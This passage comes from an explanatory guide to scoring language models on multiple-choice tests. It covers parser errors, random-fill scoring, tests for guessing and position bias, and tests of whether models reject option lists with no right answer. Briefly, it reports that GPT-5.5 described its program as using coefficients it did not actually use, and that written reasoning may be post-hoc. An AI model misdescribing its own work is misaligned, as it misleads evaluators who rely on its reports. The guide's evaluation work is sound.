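| Ask again and get every answer | 66% |
| Drop | 75% |

Dropping the unparsed replies puts the second model nine points ahead of the first, although the two have the same knowledge. In general, dropping raises the score by the unparsed share times the difference in accuracy between readable and unparsed items. Here that is 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.30), or nine points. If the unparsed replies were spread evenly over easy and hard items, that difference would be zero and dropping them wouldn't change the score. But long problems are the most likely to hit a length limit, so a tester shouldn't assume an even spread without checking.

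Marking unparsed replies wrong has the opposite fault, because it treats a formatting failure as a lack of knowledge. It is still the better default, since a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. A report can also include the highest score the model could have had, $(R+U)/N$, which is 80% for the second model. If another model scores between 60% and 80%, the unparsed replies could determine which of the two is ahead.

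Asking again is the only way to handle an unreadable reply that brings in new information, but the tester has to choose which questions to repeat. If a reply was cut off, the tester should ask again with a higher length limit, and if a network error occurred, the tester should resend the question. An abstention is a result, and a follow-up prompt that requires a letter would turn it into a forced choice. If the program always takes the most probable next token, sending the same prompt with the same limit will usually produce the same reply.

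The documentation of the MMLU-Pro code from Wang and colleagues lists options for repeating items that hit the length limit and items that received no answer. It also lists an option to retry wrong answers, which it describes as useful for testing, and the sample command sets this to two retries. Using that option for a published score would be a serious error, because a model that guesses among ten options would be right at least once in three attempts with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%, instead of 10%.

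### Random options on MMLU-Pro

The random options that Wang and colleagues fill in when both patterns fail have the same effect as paying $1/n$ of a point for each unparsed reply and then adding noise. If $U$ replies are unparsed, the number of lucky hits has a mean of $U/n$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{U \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 replies to ten-option items cannot be parsed, replacing them with random guesses gives 10 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Compared with marking those replies wrong, this raises the score by an average of 1.0 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With four options, the average rise is 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.43.

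The noise is unrelated to the model. Two models with identical replies could get different scores, and one model's score could change if the tester ran the scoring program again with different random numbers. A tester who wants to award $1/n$ can add $U/n$ to the number of right answers, which gives the same average without the noise. Whether an abstention deserves that credit depends on the scoring rule, but a blank reply caused by a lost connection surely doesn't deserve it.

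A random guess on MMLU-Pro scores slightly more than a tenth of a point on average. ekurtic points out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that 17% of the items have between three and nine options. Wang and colleagues report an average of 9.47 options per item, so the average chance of guessing correctly, which is $1/n$ for an item with $n$ options, must lie between about 10.8% and 11.5%.

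Random filling can also hide format problems. A model that never gives a readable answer scores 0% if the program marks unparsed replies wrong, which is easy to notice. With random options it scores about 11%, like a model that reads every question and guesses. On a five-option test, random filling would have raised MoonDream's score from 8.9% to roughly 20% or more, provided that its readable answers were at least as good as guesses, and the score would no longer have indicated a format problem.

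Some programs that run MMLU-Pro still assign a random answer when they cannot read a reply. *Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, chigkim's version for models on a user's own computer, does this in "the same way as the original script". It also prints the number of random guesses, the number that were correct, and a second score that excludes them all. The counts are an improvement because they let a reader remove the guesses from the main score. The second score favours models that fail to give a readable answer on hard questions, because it leaves those questions out.

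For its archived *MMLU Pro* leaderboard, the testing company Vals AI (2026) uses a pattern that searches only for the correct letter. If the correct answer is B, a reply gets credit only if it contains "answer is B" or "Answer: B". As described, this method marks unparsed replies wrong rather than assigning them a random option. But it can't count them, because replies that give a wrong letter fail to match too. It would also give credit for "At first the answer is B, but on reflection the answer is D".

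Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained with the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports simple accuracy from a built-in scorer and doesn't specify how it scores unparsed replies. By default, it shows the model no worked examples, while the original protocol shows five. Two scores labelled "MMLU-Pro" may therefore differ in the prompt, the parser and the treatment of unparsed replies.

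Wang and colleagues write that the choice of extraction method has only a minor impact on their results. That is plausible for models that follow the worked examples, but even a minor impact can change a ranking. The top three models on the Vals AI leaderboard of September 2026 scored 92.38%, 91.59% and 91.50%. If the parser missed 1% of the leader's replies, and about 92% of those were correct, the leader would lose 0.92 points and fall to third place.

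### Checking the parser by hand

Measuring how often a parser misreads replies requires reading some of them. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, people read 1,000 replies and sorted the invalid ones into five kinds, including replies that matched none of the given choices. Yeom and colleagues drew 1,080 replies across three tests, one reply for each combination of test, model, question language and reply language.

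A single tester can read fewer replies by concentrating on those the parser is likely to have got wrong. Suppose a model gave 10,000 replies. The parser found the requested phrase in 9,400, used a fallback pattern on 450 and could not read the other 150. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 27 fallback replies and 9 unparsed ones. The tester would do better to read all 150 unparsed replies, 150 fallback replies and 300 with the requested phrase.

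If none of those 300 is misread, the error rate for the requested phrase is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample of 300 only about one time in twenty. If 15 of the 150 sampled fallback replies are misread, the estimate for all 450 is 45. If 90 of the unparsed replies also clearly choose an option, the parser has mishandled about 135 replies in total, or 1.35%. Small samples prove much less. All 14 fallback replies in the human sample of Yeom and colleagues were read correctly, but an error rate as high as 19% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

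For each reply, the reader should record:

- the letter the parser found and the pattern that found it
- the option the model chose, or the class of non-answer if it chose none
- whether the reply was cut off
- whether the reasoning supports the chosen option
- any fault in the item

The chosen option and the reasoning need separate entries. When reviewers for Yeom and colleagues judged whole replies, the letter comparison agreed with them only 85.6% of the time, mainly because the reviewers rejected correct options that came with incorrect justifications, which is not a parsing error. Faulty items are also common enough to need their own entry. In a separate check of 144 MMMLU items in different languages, the reviewers found 23 whose options no longer matched the originals. A model that rejects every option on such an item may be right.

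The reader should not see the answer key, the model's name or the letter the parser extracted until the entries are final, since any of them could influence how they read an ambiguous reply. A second person can read a tenth of the sample to show how often careful readers disagree. If the audit leads to new patterns, the tester should run them on every model's replies and check them on a fresh sample, because patterns written to fix 15 known errors will do well on those 15.

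## Telling random guessing from reasoning

Once the parser has correctly extracted the model's letter, the tester knows which option the model chose but not how it chose. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues wrote that Pixtral and Llama picked options at random when the models skipped the reasoning, but a single letter isn't enough evidence for that claim. The tester has to change the question and see what happens to the answer, or read the model's working.

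### Four ways to reach a letter

In the pencil problem, three pencils cost 2 euros, and the model has to choose the cost of 27 from 12, 15, 18, 21 and 27 euros. It can arrive at 18 in four ways:

| Route | In the pencil problem | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and matching | Nine groups of three cost 9 × 2 = 18 euros, and 18 is on the list. | Near 1 |
| Eliminating, then guessing | A pencil costs more than 50 cents and less than a euro, so 12 and 27 are out. Pick one of the other three. | 1/3 |
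| Working backwards | Try 18: it buys nine groups of three, which is 27 pencils. It fits. | Near 1 |
| Picking without regard to content | Choose C because it is in the middle, or for no reason. | 1/5 if the key is evenly spread |

Picking without regard to content is uniform guessing if every option is equally likely. Guessing after elimination is informed guessing.

A test-setter can count solving a problem as reasoning, and picking an option without regard to its content as not reasoning. Working backwards from the options is also reasoning, but it may be much easier than solving the problem. For example, a model asked which whole number satisfies x³ + x = 30 only has to try 3 if that is one of the options. The model then has to recognise an answer, which may or may not be the ability the test is meant to measure.

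Researchers disagree about how to interpret answers reached by eliminating wrong options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, treat elimination as a skill that multiple-choice tests are meant to measure, and compare it to the way students with partial knowledge guess. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, treat it as a way of exploiting the format, because people who use a model rarely give it a list of answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) similarly treats multiple-choice accuracy as an upper bound when comparing formats, because the options help a chatbot that hasn't found the relevant news.

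Whether elimination should count toward a model's score depends on what the score is for. A model that sorts customer complaints into five fixed categories will always have a list of options, so elimination is part of its job. A model that calculates prices won't have such a list. In both cases, the model's knowledge only narrows the options on the test, and its final pick is still a guess. Elimination scoring, which gives credit for each wrong option ruled out, doesn't require that guess.

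### Comparing the score with chance

The simplest check uses only the score. A model that guesses uniformly on 100 five-option items gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. It gets 28 or more right only about 3% of the time, so 28 is the lowest score that rejects, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the model guessed uniformly on every item.

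A model can score high enough to reject uniform guessing without solving any items. If it rules out two wrong options on every item and guesses among the other three, it gets 33 right on average. A score near 20 can also come from a model that isn't only guessing. A model that solves 5 items and guesses on the other 95 gets 24 on average and scores below 28 about four times in five. One that solves 20 items and consistently misreads the other 80 scores 20 without guessing at all.

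Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, applied this check to exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. The questions had different numbers of options, so the chance score was the average of $1/n$, which was 28%. GPT-4o scored 56.7% and Claude 3.5 scored 61.5%, clearly above chance. Two much smaller models, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B, scored 21.9% and 31.0%, which Gabay and colleagues describe as not significantly above chance.

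Whether luck could explain Llama's score, 3 points above chance, depends on how one counts the repeats. Gabay and colleagues asked each question five times with each of two prompts, and their percentages fit a sample of 170 multiple-choice questions. If a model gives the same answer to a question every time, there are 170 independent results, and the standard deviation at chance is about 3.4 percentage points, so a 3-point lead is unremarkable. If it guesses afresh each time, there are 1,700 independent guesses with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and luck would rarely put it 3 points ahead. The paper's introduction gives Llama 27.9% instead, which would be almost exactly chance. Mathstral scored 6 points below chance, so fresh uniform guessing is a poor explanation for its score too, and non-answers or consistent mistakes are more likely.

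### Shuffling the options and asking again

A tester can check whether a model is guessing by asking each question twice, shuffling the options each time, and comparing the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. For example, 18 euros counts as the same answer whether it is option C or option E.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the answers is stable, meaning that the model chooses the same content every time, rightly or wrongly. On the other items it guesses uniformly, and two such guesses agree one time in $n$. The expected agreement $r$ between the runs is

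$$r = c + \frac{1-c}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{r - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

If a model scores 52% on five-option items and its two runs agree on 85% of them, $c$ is 0.65/0.80, or about 81%. The model guesses on the remaining 19%, and a fifth of those guesses, about 4% of the test, are right. Stable right answers therefore make up 48% of the test and stable wrong answers 33%. Wrong guesses make up only 15%, so most of the model's errors are stable wrong answers.

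If the model had solved 40% of the items and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would also have been 52%, but its agreement would have been 0.40 + 0.60/5, or 52%. For any model that only solves or guesses uniformly, expected agreement equals expected accuracy. Agreement well above accuracy suggests that the model is making consistent mistakes, in which case chance-corrected accuracy subtracts too much.

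The estimate of the stable share $c$ is rough on a short test. With 100 items, an agreement of 85% is compatible with a $c$ anywhere from about 72% to 90%. Informed guessing also inflates the estimate. A model that always narrows the list to two options and picks one at random gives the same answer in both runs half the time. The formula then gives a stable share of 37.5%, although none of the model's answers is stable. Items with a non-answer in either run need a separate count.

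Repeating the question without shuffling the options is a weaker test, because a model that always picks the most probable next token will usually repeat an arbitrary choice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a design for four-option questions that combines shuffling with repetition. The options rotate through four orders, so the correct one appears once in each position, and the model answers five times in each order. A tester can then see whether an answer varies between attempts, between orders, or both.

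#### Why the marks alone are not enough

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, 1,037 five-option questions from the American law-school admission test. The models took the questions in the original order and in a shuffled one, and Ku compared only which items were right in each run. GPT-5 got 12 wrong in the original order. After shuffling, it got 2 of those right and 3 others wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

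This apparent stability could also come from guessing. A model that guessed uniformly on 15 items and solved the rest would be expected to produce nearly the same counts, with 12 wrong at first, then 2 or 3 changing from wrong to right and 2 or 3 from right to wrong. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether GPT-5 chose the same wrong options both times.

Ku also drew five replies per question and concluded that the strongest models typically repeat their wrong answer all five times. But a majority vote over GPT-5's five replies corrected 18 of the 28 errors in its first replies, so GPT-5 did not repeat most of those wrong answers all five times.

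The marks are more informative for a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B. It got 449 questions wrong in the original order, but answered 158 of them (35%) correctly when the order was shuffled. A mixture of uniform guesses and consistent mistakes can't explain this, because guessing would get only 20% of these questions right after shuffling and consistent mistakes would stay wrong. The model must have ruled out some options on some questions, or solved them on one attempt and made a mistake on the other.

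A model may answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, a misleading passage made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, as they kept returning the same wrong answer.

#### Changing the number of options

In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated guessing by varying the number of answer options. They asked models to predict which of 2 to 10 training recipes would work best on a dataset. If a model solves a fixed share of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy should fall towards that share as the number of recipes grows. The expected curve fitted the results of all four models well.

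I would not take the good fit as proof of guessing, because consistent mistakes can produce a similar curve. A longer list is more likely to contain a wrong recipe that the model tends to choose. Ren and colleagues found that the models did tend to choose certain recipes, switching on just 6 to 23% of the question pairs when only the dataset changed.

### Models that follow the letter

A model that always answers A is not random, but the shuffle test makes it look like a pure guesser. Each shuffle puts a different option under A, so the model's choices agree in content only one time in $n$, and the estimated $c$ is zero. The tester can catch this by also comparing the letters chosen, which will agree 100% of the time.

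In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave 26 small open models statements to judge, with the options "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". Thirteen of the models answered A, which stood for "Yes", almost every time, although "Yes" was correct for only about 17% of the statements. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 gave answers that looked random in content. These models had been choosing A for its letter or its position, not because it stood for "Yes".

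A system can score well and still have a milder position bias. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 84% of 50 four-option questions correctly but chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers asked again with the options rearranged and took the majority answer across three orders, which changed four answers and raised accuracy to 92%.

Even then the system chose D 20 times. With only four errors left, at least 16 of those choices must have been right, so D was probably correct more often than the 12 or 13 times expected if the key used each letter equally. Evaluators should therefore compare letter counts with the key rather than with an even split.

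A model with little position bias can also be unstable, changing its answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and measured how often the content of the chosen option changed in at least one rotation. This flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama reasoned before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate stayed at about 53%.

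The same figures suggest that Llama wasn't guessing uniformly. Without reasoning, it gave the same answer in every rotation on 45% of the questions. If it got all of those questions right and a quarter of the rest, its accuracy would be 59%, which is what it scored. Some of the unchanging answers were surely wrong, so it must have got more than a quarter of the rest right.

In current models the bias is often small, but not everywhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option under A throughout MMLU, then under B, C and D, and recorded the largest difference in accuracy between positions:

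| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points | 19.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 20.8 points |

Li and colleagues found almost no position bias when DeepSeek models used their thinking mode. The bias may remain when a tester uses a small model, turns reasoning off or works in a language other than English.

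### Hiding the options

A model that can solve a question should usually manage without the list. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested this on 670 atmospheric-science problems. With the four options visible, the model returned a letter. With the options hidden, it had to write a program that calculated the answer. Three of the six models show the size of the difference:

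| Model | Options shown | Options shown, chance-corrected | Options hidden | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |

Small numerical errors can't explain the gap, because the hidden-options scores count any value within 20% of the key as correct. Faulty answer keys explain some of it. Ran and colleagues flagged 19 of the 67 templates used for the problems, and removing them reduced the gap from 20–39 points to 12–27. A faulty key lowers scores more when the options are hidden, because a model that is shown the options can still pick the keyed one.

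The replies show one cause of the remaining gap. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model often reached the same value with the options visible, then chose the nearest option. In some replies, models stated that their value wasn't on the list. Claude 3 Opus earned a point on the semicircle problem through this kind of forced choice. Writing a program is an extra burden for weak models, but on a separate set of problems, the stronger models' scores with programs and in prose were within 3 points of each other.

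Raman and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 25 models on 15 sets of questions. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw no options. To allow for lucky guesses, they raised each free-text score to what the model would have got by also guessing on the four-option questions it missed, so 60% became 70%. Reasoning models still tended to score above these adjusted scores when they saw the options, so uniform guessing didn't fully explain the difference.

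Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In the other cases, the model may have eliminated wrong options, worked backwards, used a cue in the wording, or done better on a second attempt. The comparison covers only questions whose free-text answers a program could check, which leaves out essays and most explanations.

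Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned before seeing the options. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) applied the same idea to questions about videos. One of their systems, Gaia, scored 82.3% on a set of long videos when it had the options from the start, and 79.2% when it searched the video without them and saw them only at the last step. Its free-text answers scored 58.7% or 53.3%, depending on which model judged them.

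So having the options during the search accounted for about 3 points of the 24-to-29-point gap. The rest arose at the final step, where choosing an answer is easier than producing one and a judge may reject a loosely worded reply. Gaia could still eliminate options or guess at that step, despite seeing the options only then. But the result does mean that testers shouldn't attribute the whole gap between the two formats to guessing, or treat it as evidence of memorised questions, as Piercy and colleagues also argue.

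Answer options can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, compared results with and without options on the same items. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one item, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

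### Hiding the question

The opposite check is to give the model the options without the question. If the model still scores above chance, the options themselves contain clues to the answer. In the pencil problem, the correct answer, 18, is the middle value, so a model that always picks the middle value gets it right.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a prompt for telling random guessing from reasoning. The model must answer from the choices alone, using any strategy, and then guess the missing question. A second model judges whether that guess matches the original question.

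Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three tests, with the questions hidden. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 when the models could see the questions.

Such results are usually taken to mean that the models rely on shallow cues, and some models did. One item asked which option could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a kitchen item such as a gas stove, that strategy no longer worked.

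However, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that models do not necessarily rely on shallow shortcuts when they answer correctly without the question. They read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC and found that the models also recalled facts, rejected false statements, and tried to reconstruct the question and answer it. When a model inferred a question, its version matched the original in meaning in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. A model that works out the question from the options and then answers correctly is using the knowledge the test was written to measure, as well as the knowledge needed to infer the question.

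I find this persuasive as an objection to treating every point above chance as cheating, but weaker as a defence of the test. The researchers can't rule out that the models saw some of the items in training, although no inferred question matched an original word for word. And if a model can answer an item without the question, that item is a poor measure of whether the model understood the question, even if it reached the answer by clever reasoning.

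The result also affects the comparison with chance. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) discusses whether random guessing is a suitable baseline for language models. If a model scores 45% without the question, a score of 48% with it is weak evidence that the model used the question, even though chance is 25%. But the three-point difference doesn't measure how much the model reasoned, because a model that could have answered from the options alone may still have solved the problem when it saw the question.

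### Comparing the working with the letter

If a reply includes working, the tester can note the value it reaches before looking at the final letter. For example, if option B is 15 euros and the working ends at 16, which isn't an option, then answering "B" is a forced choice of the nearest value. If the working ends at 18, which is another option, answering "B" suggests that the model matched the value to the wrong letter or chose some other way. This check isn't possible for replies without working, like those that Igualde-Sáez and colleagues took for random picks.

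*CLR-Bench* (Dong, Hong and colleagues, 2024) graded the explanation as well as the answer. On 1,018 college questions in computer science, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.3% for answers alone and 39.0% when it also needed a sound explanation. Dong and colleagues conclude that models tend to guess.

The drop is not a guessing rate. The questions include open-ended ones, which have no options to guess from. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 45.9% to 8.7% on those and from 82.5% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice items. Some of the multiple-choice drop may well be due to guessing, but a model can also solve an item and explain it badly.

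If a model's written reasoning supports a different option from the one it selects, that is good evidence that the reasoning didn't produce the choice. A match is weaker evidence that it did, because the model may have chosen the letter first and written a justification afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports evidence of this, finding that a simple classifier could predict the final answer from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) before the model had written any reasoning. That doesn't prove the reasoning had no effect, since a model may lean towards an answer and then confirm it.

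Models also don't always choose an answer before they reason. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a test on medical questions in which the researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each step and looked up the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the model had chosen first, its eventual answer should have had a high probability from the start, but the researchers found that the probability was low at first.

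A model's written working can also misdescribe its calculation. According to GPT-5.5's description, its program used the coefficients required by the problem. Ran and colleagues found that it used a different set, which someone who read only the description would have missed.

A tester can check whether a model's letter follows from its working by shuffling the options, keeping the finished working fixed, and asking for the letter again. If the working ends at 18 euros, the model should give the letter that now labels 18 euros. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that the model often repeats the old letter when the working ends with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". The working should therefore end with the value, and the tester should remove any letter from it before shuffling.

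## Testing whether a model can reject a list with no right answer

A Kangaroo problem includes the right answer among its options, so a model whose result matches no option has made a mistake. To test whether a model can reject a list with no right answer, the tester needs problems that the model can solve but whose options leave out the solution. The tester can make these from any existing test by removing the right answers.

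### Deleting or replacing the right option

The tester can delete the right option and say in the prompt that the model may answer ABSTAIN. In the pencil problem, the right answer is 18, so deleting it leaves 12, 15, 21 and 27. The tester can instead replace 18 with "None of the above", so there are still five options and C is still the correct answer.

| Model's behaviour | Original list | 18 deleted | 18 replaced |
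|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 18 and rejects lists without it | C, right | ABSTAIN, right | C, right |
| Gets 18 and settles for the nearest value | C, right | 15 or 21, wrong | 15 or 21, wrong |
| Gets 16 and rejects lists without it | No answer, wrong | ABSTAIN, right | C, right |
| Picks a letter at random | Right one time in five | Always wrong | Right one time in five |

The model that calculates 16 does better on the altered lists than on the original, even though its arithmetic is wrong each time. So the most informative altered items are those the model solved in their original form.

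Deleting the correct option gives a guesser no credit, but the parser has to recognise an abstention. Replacing it with "None of the above" works with any program that reads answer letters, and with systems that always have to choose. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three such systems, called decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of text. On lists with no right choice, two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, chose something every time, with a mean confidence between 49% and 87%. The drawback of replacement is that a model may favour or avoid the phrase "None of the above" regardless of the question.

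The format also affects the result, so a rejection rate means little unless the format is known. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) compares three formats on the same items. In one, the correct answer was deleted and the instructions allowed the model to answer "none". Eleven models still chose an option on 12% to 97.5% of the items. Each model's rate in this format was between its rates in the other two. One of those listed "none" as an option, and the other pooled the options for several questions into one list.

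### Checking the options that remain

Deleting the keyed option doesn't guarantee that the others are wrong. One item in the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key is 1:04, but 15:60 is also on the list, so a model that chooses it after the deletion is still right. Jinhyeok Kim and Hye-Young Jung, who describe this item in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, had ChatGPT and Gemini screen 1,237 ten-option items, then decided themselves which to drop. They dropped 119 items, 47 for a labelling problem and 72 because another option could be right.

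Filtering raised GPT-5's abstention rate on the altered items from 82.5% to 88.4%, which implies that it abstained on only about 27% of the dropped items. Many of its answers to those items that looked like forced choices were probably right.

Outside mathematics, removing the correct option may make another option right. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an unborn animal, where the correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo", the previous stage of development, is a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues therefore kept only questions with one definite answer and left out lists that form a natural sequence, such as needle sizes.

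They had GPT-4o apply these rules and checked its work against human labels on 200 questions. They report 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, of 0.82. Kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one figure is wrong, and it is hard to judge how many unsuitable items remain.

### Kim and Jung's deletion test

After filtering, Kim and Jung had 1,118 items. Each model answered both the original ten-option lists and the nine-option lists three times. For the nine-option lists, the prompt gave the scoring as +4 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN. It also told the model to write out its reasoning first and to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct. Abstaining was always the best reply to these lists because they contained no right answer.

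| Model | Accuracy, original lists | Abstained, all altered lists | Solved in all three original runs | Abstained on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 92.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |

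On items it had answered correctly in all three runs with the original lists, GPT-5 still made a forced choice 10.2% of the time, or on about 110 items per run. The equivalent rates were 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. Lucky guesses on the original lists can explain few of these forced choices, because a model guessing uniformly among ten options would get an item right three times in a row only once in a thousand. Luck is harder to rule out for the GPT-4.1 models, which ran at a setting that makes them likely to repeat the same choice.

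Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model rejects a list with no right answer. GPT-4.1-mini was only 1.4 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 but rejected such lists 10 points less often. Gemini-3.0-Flash was less accurate than both GPT-5 and Claude but rejected them more often than either. GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort, so its scores may understate what it can do.

Some models abstained much more often when they wrote out their reasoning. With written reasoning, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite abstained on 86.4% of the items it had solved, compared with 30.5% when the prompt forbade any explanation. This fits the Kangaroo observation that models picked an option when they skipped the working. But GPT-5-mini, which can reason before it writes its reply, abstained about equally often with or without written reasoning.

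#### Penalties and instructions

Kim and Jung also tested three deductions for a wrong answer: half a point, one point and two points. No model's forced-choice rate on solved items moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the penalty only determines how confident a model must be before answering is better than abstaining. A model that has established that every option is wrong should abstain under all three penalties.

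The wording of the instruction mattered much more. These are the forced-choice rates on solved items, with the penalty fixed at one point:

| Model | Told only that abstaining is allowed | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
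| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The instruction to abstain if unsure helped little, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. One likely reason is that the instruction doesn't cover a model that has correctly calculated a price of 18 euros, and so isn't unsure, when that price isn't on the list.

#### Unusable replies and other subjects

Kim and Jung calculated Qwen3-8B's 89.0% abstention rate on the altered lists from usable replies only, which made up 76.9% of the total. Another 21.4% were incomplete, compared with 5.6% on the original lists, perhaps because the model kept searching for an answer that wasn't there. Counting all replies, Qwen3-8B abstained at least 68% of the time, and the figure could be as high as 92% if every unusable reply would have been an abstention.

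Mathematics may also be the easiest subject for this test, because a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed. On 340 four-option items from many subjects, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 94.0% but abstained on only 53.5% of the altered lists. Even for the items it had solved every time, it abstained on only 57.8% of the altered lists, compared with 87.2% in mathematics. The two sets also differ in the number of options, so subject may not explain the whole difference.

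### Base and aligned models

Training can make a model less likely to reject a list with no right answer. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions, and may align it by training it further on human preferences between replies. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) compared models at these stages on simple addition questions with only two options, both wrong. It counted a reply as a rejection if it objected to the options or gave the unlisted right answer.

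Every prompt included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". Some prompts added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, and others added an instruction to choose exactly one.

| Model | Rejected with warning | Rejected with no addition | Rejected when ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 53% | 16% | 16% |
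| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-trained | 30% | 12% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aligned | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, aligned | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every addition problem when one of the two options was right, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain their failures to reject lists with no right answer. Góral and colleagues conclude that alignment can impair a model's judgment. The results for the Qwen models support this, but those for DeepSeekMath don't, because instruction training lowered its rejection rate and alignment brought it back to 100%.

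The base models may also score high partly because they follow instructions poorly. A model that doesn't follow the format has less trouble rejecting both A and B. In one printed reply, the Qwen base model worked out that 59 + 63 is 122, noted that 122 wasn't listed, and then invented and answered more arithmetic questions. Given the same prompt, Claude 3 Haiku also worked out 122 but concluded that the answer was "B. 123".

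### "None of the above" as the right answer

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "None of the above" replaced one of the options. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the right option, rather than from adding the phrase. Even DeepSeek-V3, which performed best, fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when the right option was replaced. The drop was smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, where a model has to compare the merits of the options.

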